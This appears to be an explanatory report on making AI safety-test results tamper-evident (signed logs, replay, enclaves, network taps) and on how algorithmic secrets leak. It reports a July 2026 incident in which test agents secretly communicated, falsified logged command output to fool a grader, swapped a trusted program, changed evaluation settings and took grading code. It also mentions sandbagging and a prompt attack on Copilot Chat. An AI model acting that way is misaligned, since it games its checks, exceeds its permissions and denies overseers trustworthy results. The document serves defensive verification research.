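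The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tried an arrangement of this kind in 2026 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the test ran in a sealed environment on Google's side, which kept the questions and the model's weights confidential, and that only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. This makes it much harder for a developer to cheat on the questions or the grading. Someone must also check that the model in the sealed environment is the one customers use, because secrecy alone doesn't prove it.

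Most audits are far from this. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, according to how much an auditor has to take on trust. Only at the highest can the auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and they consider the top two levels technically and organisationally out of reach for now. They describe level 1 as the peak of current practice. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, to wait before moving between audit work and the industry, and to work on standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient one. (Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models and would presumably get more business from such a system.)

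A government inspecting its rival under a treaty could falsely report that the rival had failed a test, perhaps to justify leaving the agreement. The inspected side therefore needs protection too, and neither side can be the only one keeping the record.

A company's board sometimes needs the methods an outside regulator would use to check a result. An executive who wants to mislead the board may have authority over the people who run the test and the administrators who look after the logs. An internal audit team that reports to the same executive won't be much use to the board.

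A claim that a verification result is "tamper-proof" should, like any other security target, name the party the result is protected from, which may have to be the developer's chief executive.

### The chance that a decisive change goes unnoticed

The right measure of security against tampering is the probability that a change large enough to reverse a decision goes unnoticed until someone has acted on the result. The share of records that are intact is easier to calculate but can be badly misleading.

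Suppose somebody has altered 1% of a very large set of records, and an auditor checks 300 at random. The chance that all 300 are unaltered is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered record. Now suppose there are 1,000 records and somebody has altered only the one that determines the result. An auditor who checks 300 at random has a 30% chance of finding it, and would have to check 950 to have a 95% chance.

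The share of intact records is 99% in the first case and 99.9% in the second. That average makes the developer look ten times better in the second case, even though the auditor is much more likely to miss the tampering there.

An auditor can do better by first identifying the records that could decide the result and checking all of them. In the hacking test, there would be only a few, including the final total, the settings and the version of the marking program. The auditor can then check a random sample of the 400 individual entries, since a single entry usually doesn't decide the result.

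The number of entries an auditor should check depends on how close the reported score is to the threshold of 80. The auditor doesn't see the real score, but can work out how many successes somebody must have hidden if it was 80 or more. For a reported score of 60, somebody must have altered at least 20 entries, which would be hard to hide among 400.

| Reported score | Fewest hidden successes that would reverse the decision | Chance that 40 random checks miss them all | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
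|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 400 | 20 | 12% | 55 |
| 70 of 400 | 10 | 34% | 103 |
| 79 of 400 | 1 | 90% | 380 |

A developer that always checks a tenth of its entries therefore has good protection when the result is clear and almost none when it is close. People are presumably also most tempted to cheat when the result is close. For a score of 79, checking every entry would be simplest.

These probabilities hold only if the auditor chooses which entries to check after the developer has handed over the whole set, because a developer that knew the choice in advance could avoid altering those 40. They also hold only if every check of an altered entry exposes the change. If checks miss the change in half of the altered entries examined, the auditor's 95% chance in the earlier example falls to 78%, and the 30% chance falls to 15%.

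Checking entries against the original answers can't detect a changed setting either, because the answers are real. If somebody halved the time allowed, the model really did fail those tasks. The auditor has to estimate the probability of missing a decisive change separately for each link, and more checking would help most at the riskiest link. A developer can test its estimates by planting harmless changes at different links and seeing which ones its reviewers find before management would normally decide.

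### How many people or systems an attacker must corrupt

A convenient measure of difficulty is the number of independent people, keys or systems an attacker would have to corrupt to change the verdict unnoticed. For example, if a developer, an auditor and a government agency each hold a copy of the record and compare copies before acting on the record, an attacker has to corrupt all three.

As with Schechter's cost to break, the easiest route determines the figure. If one engineer acting alone can change the test settings, the figure for the whole chain is one, even if ten organisations hold copies of the record, because every copy would contain the same false result. Heavy spending on protecting stored records doesn't make tampering much harder if anyone on the testing team can edit the marking program.

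The number also means little if the parties aren't independent. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting each of three record-keepers. If those chances are independent, the attacker has a 0.1% chance of corrupting all three. But if all three use software from the same supplier, and the attacker has a 2% chance of taking over their copies through that supplier, the overall chance rises to about 2.1%, roughly 20 times as high.

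People can be linked in the same way. Two employees who must both approve a result may report to the same manager, whose bonus depends on the release. An auditor may depend on getting another contract from the developer. One administrator may be able to reset the passwords of everyone who signs. One way to find such links is to list everyone who could pressure, impersonate or overrule each party, and look for names that appear more than once. Another is to let a red team control all but one of the parties and see whether the remaining one notices a planted change.

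Reviewers can also share a weakness with what they are reviewing. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises to examine about 1,300 very long logs, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. A model reading logs of its own behaviour might miss what it missed the first time, or judge it leniently, so two such reviews wouldn't count as two independent checks.

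### The July 2026 incident

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also interfered with the testing they were part of. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate. Even if none had altered anything, their results would no longer have been independent observations of what the model could do.

Some agents altered the logs of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found commands with falsified output in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 logs, or about 7%. All the alterations they noticed were small, obvious trials. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated marking program, not people. The agents wrongly believed the program would check how they had got their answers.

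Starting on July 9, agents also replaced a trusted program in the store from which OpenAI's systems fetch software. The program came from a related hacking test, and the agents substituted one of their own. OpenAI found no evidence that any of its systems had run the replacement. If one had, an agent could have passed its task by attacking a target it had supplied itself.

On July 19, five agents built on the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI had said in August that activity that day targeted the automated systems that evaluate its models but did not ultimately affect the records those systems reviewed (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI*, 2026). Both statements can be true, since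 changing a setting needn't alter any existing record. OpenAI also began stopping the ExploitGym runs on July 19, which should have limited how many later results the new settings could influence.

An average would have been misleading here. Only 93% of the logs were free of known alterations, but nobody has shown that the alterations changed a verdict. That figure also doesn't include the changed settings, which could in principle have affected many results at once.

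The 96 is also a minimum. Wijk and colleagues knew of several cases that their search had missed, including one by the agent that set up the main message board. A developer could estimate how much such a search misses by planting alterations of its own. If the search found 60 out of 100 planted cases and 96 real ones, the developer could estimate that there were about 160 real ones in total. Even that would be too low if the real alterations were better hidden than the planted ones.

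OpenAI discovered the activity through a July 19 security alert about unusual use of credentials, ten days after the agents began trying to replace the test program. The alert didn't come from a check on the test results. In late May, an internal team had already seen agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On June 27, staff responding to another alert traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for its response in early July did not understand the significance of the messages.

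Somebody had therefore noticed something was wrong weeks before anybody stopped the tests. The measure should count a problem as noticed only when a person with the authority to withdraw the result knows it may be unreliable. Otherwise, a developer could count an alert that nobody acted on as a success.

Retrieving the grading code didn't change any score by itself, but it makes the next attempt easier because an attacker who knows what the code checks can target that and ignore the rest. Until the developer has rewritten the relevant parts, it should probably lower its estimate of how hard it is to tamper with each test that uses the code.

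The July agents were trying to raise their scores. On a test of hacking ability, an inflated score makes a model look more dangerous and would normally lead to stronger safeguards. A developer with a release date to meet would be tempted to lower the score, and a model might also score low to hide its abilities. A review that looked only for suspiciously high scores would have been appropriate for the July agents but would miss scores that had been deliberately lowered.

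The evidence about July 19 is weaker than the evidence about the altered logs. Wijk and colleagues covered events only up to July 13, within dates that OpenAI had set, and did not try to confirm OpenAI's report. OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. Still, outsiders know what the agents did on July 19 mainly from OpenAI, the company the agents deceived. A regulator deciding whether to rely on that summer's test results would need to inspect the settings and the affected runs for itself.

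## Methods that make altered results detectable

A regulator can't inspect every setting and answer behind every test result, so researchers have looked for methods that make alterations show up in a routine check. Each method protects only some of the steps between the model and the final report. Suppose again that a developer has to strengthen its safeguards if its model solves at least 80 of 400 hacking tasks. The true score is 88, and somebody wants the reported score to be 79.

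### Hashes and signed logs

A hash is a fingerprint of a file, typically 32 bytes long. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash completely. Before the test, the developer hashes the model file, the questions, the settings and the marking program, and gives the hashes to an auditor. The auditor can't reconstruct the files from the hashes, but can later check whether a file is the one the developer promised to use.

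During the test, a program logs each answer and verdict, and every new entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody later edits entry 57, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 58, and correcting entry 58 creates a mismatch in entry 59. At regular intervals the developer signs the latest hash and sends it to the auditor. The developer can still add entries at the end, but if it changes one logged before the hash was sent, the log will no longer match the hash the auditor holds.

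The outside copy of the hash is essential because a developer that held the only copy could change nine verdicts, recompute all 400 hashes in well under a second and sign the new version. Once outsiders hold the hash, the practical way to hide a change is to corrupt every holder, so the number of independent holders is a good measure of how hard this is. If the developer sends a hash once a day, an insider has up to a day to change a verdict before anyone outside could notice. The holders also have to compare their hashes, or the developer could show one log to the auditor and another to the regulator.

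A hash can reveal a short record. The score is a whole number from 0 to 400, so anyone who receives only its hash could hash all 401 possible scores and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it.

A signed log shows whether a record has changed since somebody signed it, but not whether it was true at the time. If the marking program rejects correct solutions, the log will preserve the wrong verdicts. It would also preserve command output that an agent had faked before the log recorded it, which is a real possibility after the July 2026 incident. The log can't reveal a run that nobody logged, and a hash of the promised model doesn't prove that the test used that model.

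### Re-running the computation

An auditor can check whether the model gave the recorded answers by running it again. A fresh run isn't much help in a close case, because the model's random choices will differ. If the model had an independent 22% chance of success on each task, the gap between two honest runs would have a standard deviation of about 12 tasks, so a gap of nine would be unremarkable. A replay is much more sensitive. The auditor uses the recorded prompts, answers and seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices) to check each token, as in the scheme by Rinberg and colleagues for detecting stolen weights.

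As in that scheme, rounding is an obstacle. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits but add up far more numbers, in an order that depends partly on how many requests they handle together (the batch size). *Signed but Steerable* (2026), a study of document-retrieval software, found that changing the batch size shifted results by about 10⁻⁷ with 32-bit numbers and 10⁻⁴ with 16-bit numbers. In one compressed 8-bit format, the shift reached 0.03.

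A single changed token can change the rest of an answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always picked its top-scoring token.

Their own method allows for such differences. At each position, the auditor measures how far the recorded token fell short of the token that should have been selected. A matching token scores zero, and more than 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. The auditor averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold that the researchers set from honest runs to give a 1% false-alarm rate.

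This method could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original almost perfectly with 300 tokens. That is useful because secretly testing a compressed model is one way to lower a score. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect. For one model, the basic method couldn't reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness of the model's choices when the honest runs came from several kinds of hardware. Widening the tolerance to accommodate more machines also lets more tampering go undetected.

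Karvonen and colleagues also tested a faster check, which compares compressed snapshots of the model's internal values and detects the 4-bit compression after only two tokens. But a developer could pass this check with false answers by writing them by hand, running them through the real model and submitting the genuine snapshots, because the check shows only that the right model processed the text, not that the model generated it.

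Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that an auditor usually needs no tolerance for numerical differences. Repeated runs gave identical results to the last bit when the hardware, software and batch size stayed the same. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. In other cases, an auditor can reproduce the calculation exactly if they know the chip type, the exact weights, how the developer divided the model among chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

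The auditor doesn't need the same chips, because Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. In a test on one part of a small model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. The program doesn't yet handle training, chips from other makers, or the mixture-of-experts design that most frontier models use.

As with checks of stored entries, the chance of detection depends on how many answers the auditor replays, so replaying them all would be simplest for a single close test. Sampling makes more sense for long periods of ordinary use, where Cankaya calculates that 3,200 random samples would give a 96% chance of catching a developer that misreports 0.1% of its records. Replaying that many samples a day would occupy roughly 30 or more server processors.

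Replay can reveal a swapped model or altered answers, but not a changed test environment, so the auditor has to check the rest of the test separately. The auditor can easily rerun the marking program, but may have to rebuild the simulated network to check the environment. The auditor should also choose the seeds, because a developer that chose them could run the test with five sets of seeds and submit the worst result, which would pass any replay.

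The other difficulty is that the auditor needs access to the weights, and every extra copy is another one to steal.

### Replaying records inside a rival's data centre

Cankaya's system overview for rival states proposes solving this problem by keeping the evidence in the inspected state's own building. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published the design as a working draft.

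1. Devices called network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers and hash it. The inspecting state receives only the hashes, and the inspected state keeps the data.
2. The inspected state keeps a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work, such as the answer to a particular prompt.
3. The inspecting state later challenges some of the hashes at random.
4. The inspected state loads the matching data into an isolated room in the same data centre. The room contains at least three small computer clusters. Each state trusts one of them, and a third party trusts another.
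5. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes and repeats the computation.
6. If the clusters agree, a very short result leaves the room.

The inspected state fails the challenge if the data is missing or doesn't match its hash. If a computation doesn't reproduce the recorded output, or the clusters disagree, the two states have to investigate. The inspected state also receives a copy of everything the taps send out and recalculates the hashes to check that the taps aren't leaking its secrets.

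Neither state has to trust the other's chips, or even all of its own. A small, simple device can send the inputs to a fast but untrusted AI chip without revealing the answer the inspected state claims to have got, so the chip can't fake a match.

The taps would help reveal unreported test runs, a problem that a signed log does not solve. A developer that ran a test five times and reported only one run would have to explain the traffic from the other four, provided the questions or answers crossed a tapped link.

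The design is meant to catch a state that wants to keep its cheating secret. Such a state has no reason to cheat if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, is greater than the expected gain. If that loss would be 20 times the expected gain, a detection chance above 5% would be enough. The risk of detection doesn't deter a state willing to break the agreement openly.

A mismatch could also be an accident, such as a software fault or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. Even if one in a million failed by accident, the inspectors would get several false alarms a day. If they forgave too many mismatches, a cheat could blame the equipment, but if they treated each one as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse. The two states would need to agree on an investigation procedure in advance, and the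 draft doesn't include one.

Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Similar network taps already monitor stock exchanges, but nobody has built the complete system, and some of its components don't exist yet.

The draft's fallback is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the inspected state prove that a computation gave a certain output without revealing the weights. These proofs are slow, but estimates of the time they take differ enormously. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights, assuming a separate proof for each token. Cankaya instead counts one proof for the whole finished answer, which takes about 13 minutes on one chip. At that rate, 100 chips could check about 11,000 answers a day. However, current proofs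 use whole-number arithmetic, so they don't reproduce the original rounding exactly.

### Attestation and secure enclaves

Another approach is to run the test in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read or change. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how an outsider can check what is in the enclave through remote attestation. The outsider sends the enclave a fresh random number. The processor returns a report containing that number and a hash of the enclave's initial software and settings, signed with a key that traces back to the chip maker. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report, and the outsider compares the hash with that of the software it approved.

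*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this to safety tests. The developer loads its encrypted model into an enclave, and the auditor adds encrypted questions and marking code. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, questions and code to the score. It then publishes the statement in an append-only log. Unlike an entry in an ordinary signed log, this entry contains evidence of how the score was produced. Customers can later ask for proof that the model answering them is the one identified in the statement.

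Their prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on an ordinary processor and was about 100 times slower than a standard AI chip. The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of an AI chip, but the prices listed later imply about 48 times. The lower figure seems to compare the AI chip with an ordinary processor that isn't running an enclave.

The prototype also had to use a compressed model, which answered 51.4% of one benchmark's questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the AI chip. Compression was not the only difference between the two setups. The signed statement correctly identifies the compressed model, but a gap of that size could easily take a score below a safety threshold, so the developer and auditor have to agree on which version to test.

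Everyone has to trust the chip maker, so Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers. This makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely. Suppose an attacker has an independent 10% chance of breaking each of three makers' enclaves. The chance of forging all three results is 0.1%, but the chance of breaking at least one enclave and stealing the model or the questions is 27%.

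### Double Blind Evals

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report the test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the auditing institute AVERI. They believe it was the first use of enclaves to run one organisation's private test on another's frontier-class model without either organisation seeing the other's material. Many of them work for Google, AVERI or OpenMined, which makes the software. A 2024 trial used GPT-2, by then a very old model, and five test items.

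In the intended procedure, each side first checks the enclave's signed hash. The developer then uploads its encrypted weights, the evaluator uploads its encrypted questions, and each side approves the other's code. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to the recipients both sides agreed on, and shuts down. The side that pays for the enclave can switch it off but has no other special powers.

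Both sides may want to hide some of their code, but hidden code could copy the other side's secrets. The design allows hidden sections only if a program confirms that every function they use is on an approved list, and none of the approved functions can send data out.

The test ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. The questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. They covered dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Google was not supposed to see the questions or the answers, and AVERI did not get the weights. In a second test, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts to try to get harmful content from the same model.

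Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at less than 5%, but they take the figure from a 2023 Nvidia blog post and don't report a measurement of their own. An enclave on an AI chip plausibly slows computation far less than the earlier prototype on an ordinary processor did. The legal agreements and code reviews took more effort than the computing.

The pilot fell short of the design in several ways. Rewriting Google's private code to use only public software would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect everything or check it against the approved list. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, because the build process uses private signing keys. Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

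That last point matters most if Google is suspected of cheating. The paper's argument for enclaves is that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to conspire to deceive a user. In the pilot, the cloud provider also owned the model and verified the attestation, so one dishonest company may have been enough. The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can run a test without exchanging their secrets, but weaker evidence that the developer couldn't have changed the result.

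Trask and colleagues also speculate that an enclave would stop immediately if a model tried to alter its own test environment, because the hash would no longer match. This would be valuable after the July 2026 incident, but it probably needs more than ordinary attestation. If the hash covers only the initial software and settings, changing the program while it runs might not change the hash.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

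Larger models run on many chips, so they don't fit in a one-chip enclave. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip, or a small group of them, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. This "guarantee processor" would monitor all data going into and out of the AI chip and sign statements about the chip's work. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its signing key.

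The devices could combine their statements to describe a job running on thousands of chips. They could also enforce rules, for example by blocking further training of a model until a scheduled test was complete. To make the system acceptable to rivals, Petrie and colleagues want the design to be public and suggest that any change to the rules should need approval from several states.

Nobody has built this at scale. Petrie and colleagues say the physical security and the checking methods could take several years to develop. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), however, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

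### When a state is the suspected cheat

A state that wants to cheat may be able to order its chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers to help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task of checking such a state into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that the state used its computers as it declared, and that the declared models have the required properties, such as a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. They also have to rule out large undeclared projects in known data centres, and hidden data centres. A cheating state will target the weakest of these checks, so a genuine test result gives little assurance if the state is running a more dangerous model somewhere else.

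The paper proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four parts. Security features inside AI chips would reveal the most, but they have a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. A hardware flaw may also be impossible to repair, and the researchers estimate that replacing four million AI chips would cost $120 billion.

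Network taps are the second layer, and sensors that measure power use and other physical signals are the third. Inspectors could add both to existing chips. The sensors would show whether the chips were doing more work than the state had declared. Trusted computers would repeat parts of the declared work. A state might still be able to invent records that pass this partial check, so the inspectors would need further tests to detect fake records.

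The remaining layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. These need little new technology, so states could use them soonest. They are more promising for detecting a secret training project, which involves many people, than a changed verdict, which may be the work of one person.

Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and a single test is much smaller. They propose having trusted computers run tests on the declared model, so that inspectors don't have to rely on the state's own record. They expect that states could probably get around the technical layers until research has made substantial progress.

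### The methods compared

| Method | What it checks | What users must trust | Measure of success | Measure of difficulty | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed log | Whether a record changed after signing | At least one outside holder of the latest hash | Chance that a later change is noticed | Number of independent holders to corrupt | Ready |
| Replay with a tolerance | Whether the named model gave the recorded answers | The auditor's machines and copy of the model | Chance of detecting a given change at a 1% false-alarm rate | How closely a substitute must imitate the model | Working software, tested on small and medium models |
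| Exact replay | The same, to the last bit | The same, plus any program that imitates the chips | Chance that the sample includes a false answer | Effort to invent inputs that reproduce every bit | Repeat runs match; imitation program covers small models |
| Taps and random challenges | Whether traffic matches declared work | One's own cluster and the physical security of the site | Chance of catching a given share of false records | Number of devices and guards to defeat at once | Working draft |
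| Attested enclave | Which software, model and questions produced a result | The chip maker and whoever verifies the signature | Chance that a false result fails attestation | Cost of extracting a signing key or breaking the enclave | One-chip pilots |
| Guarantee processor | The same, across many chips | The public design, the factory and the enclosure | Chance that a false statement fails the check | Cost of opening the enclosure without erasing the key | Proposal |
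| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Whether anyone knows of cheating | The sources and the people who assess them | Chance that evidence reaches the inspectors | Number of people who must keep the secret | Usable soonest |

A company that wants to protect its results from a dishonest employee could start with a signed log, outside copies of the hashes and a full replay of close results. A regulator who distrusts the company also needs control over the questions, the seeds and the marking. A state is unlikely to accept an enclave that depends on a rival state's chip maker, so the MIRI design has each state check the work on its own machines.

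### A secure record of a poor test

A reasonable objection is that these methods protect test results that mean very little. Scher and Thiergart say that the science of testing AI models is at an early stage, so many important properties may remain impossible to verify even with perfect security. Petrie and colleagues say that making tests work on models trained to underperform is a very difficult open problem.

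The strength of this objection depends on how good the tests are, because protecting results becomes more valuable as tests improve. Suppose a test wrongly clears 30% of dangerous models, and tampering hides 5% of the warnings it does give, so 33.5% of dangerous models get through. Eliminating tampering would reduce this only to 30%, while a better test that wrongly cleared 10% would reduce it to 14.5%, even with the tampering. But if the test wrongly cleared only 2%, about 7% would get through, most of them because of tampering.

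Good records can also help improve the tests. If researchers discover that some of the 400 tasks were impossible, they can remove those tasks and recalculate old scores, provided they have the original answers and know which settings produced them.

Keeping test questions private makes them less likely to leak into training data, but it also prevents outside researchers from spotting faulty ones. An evaluator could give the full set to a few independent reviewers before the test and publish some of the questions once it no longer plans to use them.

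## How algorithmic secrets leak, and how to measure the loss

A developer can rerun a test whose result it doubts, but it can't undo the leak of a technique and may never find out that a rival has learned it. Limits on outgoing traffic barely help, since a short description could leave through a busy service's answers in 41 seconds, and many leaks don't involve a computer. The developer therefore has to estimate how likely a secret is to leak and how much it would lose if it did.

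### What counts as a secret

Algorithmic secrets include code as well as ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them algorithmic insights and exclude published knowledge unless a company has built it into a private implementation.

They divide insights into three categories:

- Training-time insights change what a developer trains or how. One example is the finding that, for a fixed amount of computing power, developers had been making models too large and training them on too little data.
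- Post-training insights improve a model after its main training run. Low-rank adaptation, for instance, adjusts a finished model by training a small set of extra numbers instead of all its weights.
- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step, can do this without changing the weights.

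All three examples are public now, but before publication an employee could have explained the gist of any of them in about a minute.

The table lists six properties of an insight. The first four affect how hard it is to protect, and the last two affect how much a thief would want it.

| Property | Easier for the developer | Harder for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code | A prompt format that takes a few sentences to explain |
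| Access | A method that one small research team uses | A technique that engineers across the company have to apply |
| Medium | One document in a secured repository | Code, slides and the memories of several people |
| Observability | A training trick that leaves no trace in the model's answers | The idea of a reasoning model, which outsiders can see at work |
| Transferability | A trick that helps only one kind of model | A training method that works for many kinds |
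| Shelf life | An advantage that lasts a few weeks | An advantage that lasts for years |

The same secret often exists in several forms. If a training recipe is in the code, a design document and its developers' heads, encrypting the code protects only one of the three. This is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't match particular controls to particular kinds of insight.

Their workshop notes also recognise the value of knowing what doesn't work. An employee who says "We spent six months on that and it failed" could save a rival six months, and might easily say it without thinking of it as a secret. There may also be no document to mark confidential.

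### What worried the experts

Ten experts attended the workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten more contributed in writing. The researchers also held eight 45-minute interviews. The experts judged which attacks each of RAND's five attacker classes could carry out, and how well various defences would work. They gave yes-or-no ratings, which the researchers combined into scores from 1 to 5. The researchers then compared the attacker's score with the defender's to get a "gap score", which showed where a draft security level was too weak or too strong. For example, if an attack scored 4 and the defence against it scored 2, the level presumably needed more controls.

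Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the appendix doesn't contain them, so readers can't check how large the gaps were or how much the experts disagreed. The group of experts was also small and had only one specialist in AI research.

The resulting catalogue has 44 attack vectors, of which 38 come from RAND's earlier work on weights. The six new ones are:

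- getting information from former employees
- drawing secrets out of current employees in conversation
- watching or listening from outside a building
- planting cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later passes on secrets.

Most of these methods work well for stealing a paragraph, though they would be hopeless for stealing a terabyte. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, testers captured sensitive information in 91% of attempts just by looking around, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The companies weren't frontier AI developers, but a researcher's screen in a shared office is no harder to read than any other employee's.

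The experts worried most about human sources. Spies may bribe, blackmail or seduce employees, or get an agent hired, but the experts also stressed that employees may leak secrets by accident. AI researchers come from a culture of open discussion, and many meet at the same conferences. A stranger at a dinner might make a slightly wrong claim about training and wait for somebody to correct it. A researcher who corrects it may not realise that the correction is valuable, or remember the conversation a week later.

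Some attacks seemed feasible even for amateurs, including those that use exposed passwords, badly configured systems or former employees. These succeed mainly because the defender is careless. The experts also worried about AI tools inside the company. A coding assistant with access to all the company's code might suggest a secret technique to an engineer who isn't allowed to see it. In 2025, security researchers showed that attackers could trick GitHub's Copilot Chat into revealing private code and passwords.

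### What the court cases show

Trade-secret cases give some idea of how leaks happen, but they overrepresent leaks that leave evidence. Copying files is probably more likely to lead to a lawsuit than talking at a party.

The clearest case is Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), trial evidence showed that he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. At the time, he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, and he later founded another. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, so at least some of the material concerned computing systems rather than training techniques.

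A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August a judge threw out part of the conviction, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft conviction stands, but the judge found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally worked with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

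The theft is not reassuring for Google even if it was feeble. As plain text, 2,000 pages would be about 6 megabytes, or five to six pages a day for a year. Transfers that small would not trigger any limit designed to stop the theft of weights. Police arrested Ding in March 2024, almost two years after the copying began.

*Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by the lawyers Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, describes a different pattern in recent lawsuits. Employees allegedly copy material in their last days at work, hide the copying and move straight to a competitor. The paper advises companies to watch valuable employees more closely if they are interviewing elsewhere, selling their shares or hinting that they may resign. This is sensible, but it might have caught Ding only when he downloaded the files to his own computer, less than two weeks before he resigned. By then the files had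 been in his cloud account for months.

Elon Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of hiring its employees and encouraging them to bring secrets with them, including source code for the Grok chatbot. In June 2026, a judge dismissed the case for the second time and did not allow xAI another attempt. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that xAI had failed to show that a former engineer revealed its secrets in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports the judge's view that asking a new recruit to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

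The dismissal shows how hard it would be to prove a leak, but it doesn't show that one took place. Researchers normally describe their previous work in job interviews, and a useful idea could easily come up without anyone intending to steal it.

Apple is making similar accusations against OpenAI, in a case about consumer hardware rather than algorithms. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that Apple first sued over two former employees, then alleged that at least 11 more had kept or used its information when they moved to OpenAI. If the allegations are true, Apple had missed most of the leaks when it first sued.

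### Compartments, from ISL1 to ISL5

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose, as their main defence, dividing secrets into compartments that are open only to people who need them. Their five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, follow the pattern of RAND's levels for weights, and higher levels require stricter separation between compartments.

They illustrate this with an imaginary company. One team has a recipe for training models with much less computing power than competitors need. Dr Chen, on another team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data.

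| Level | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What separates the teams |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | She opens the internal repository and reads the whole recipe | Nothing, once she has logged in |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the recipe team's leader, who sends a summary | Custom and managers' judgment |
| ISL3 | A recipe researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and sends it through a monitored channel | Code names, lists of authorised people and automatic access controls |
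| ISL4 | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a unique mark | Separate encryption keys, and software that tracks anything derived from the summary |
| ISL5 | An administrative office passes on her request, and the summary arrives on a storage device under a two-person rule | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers |

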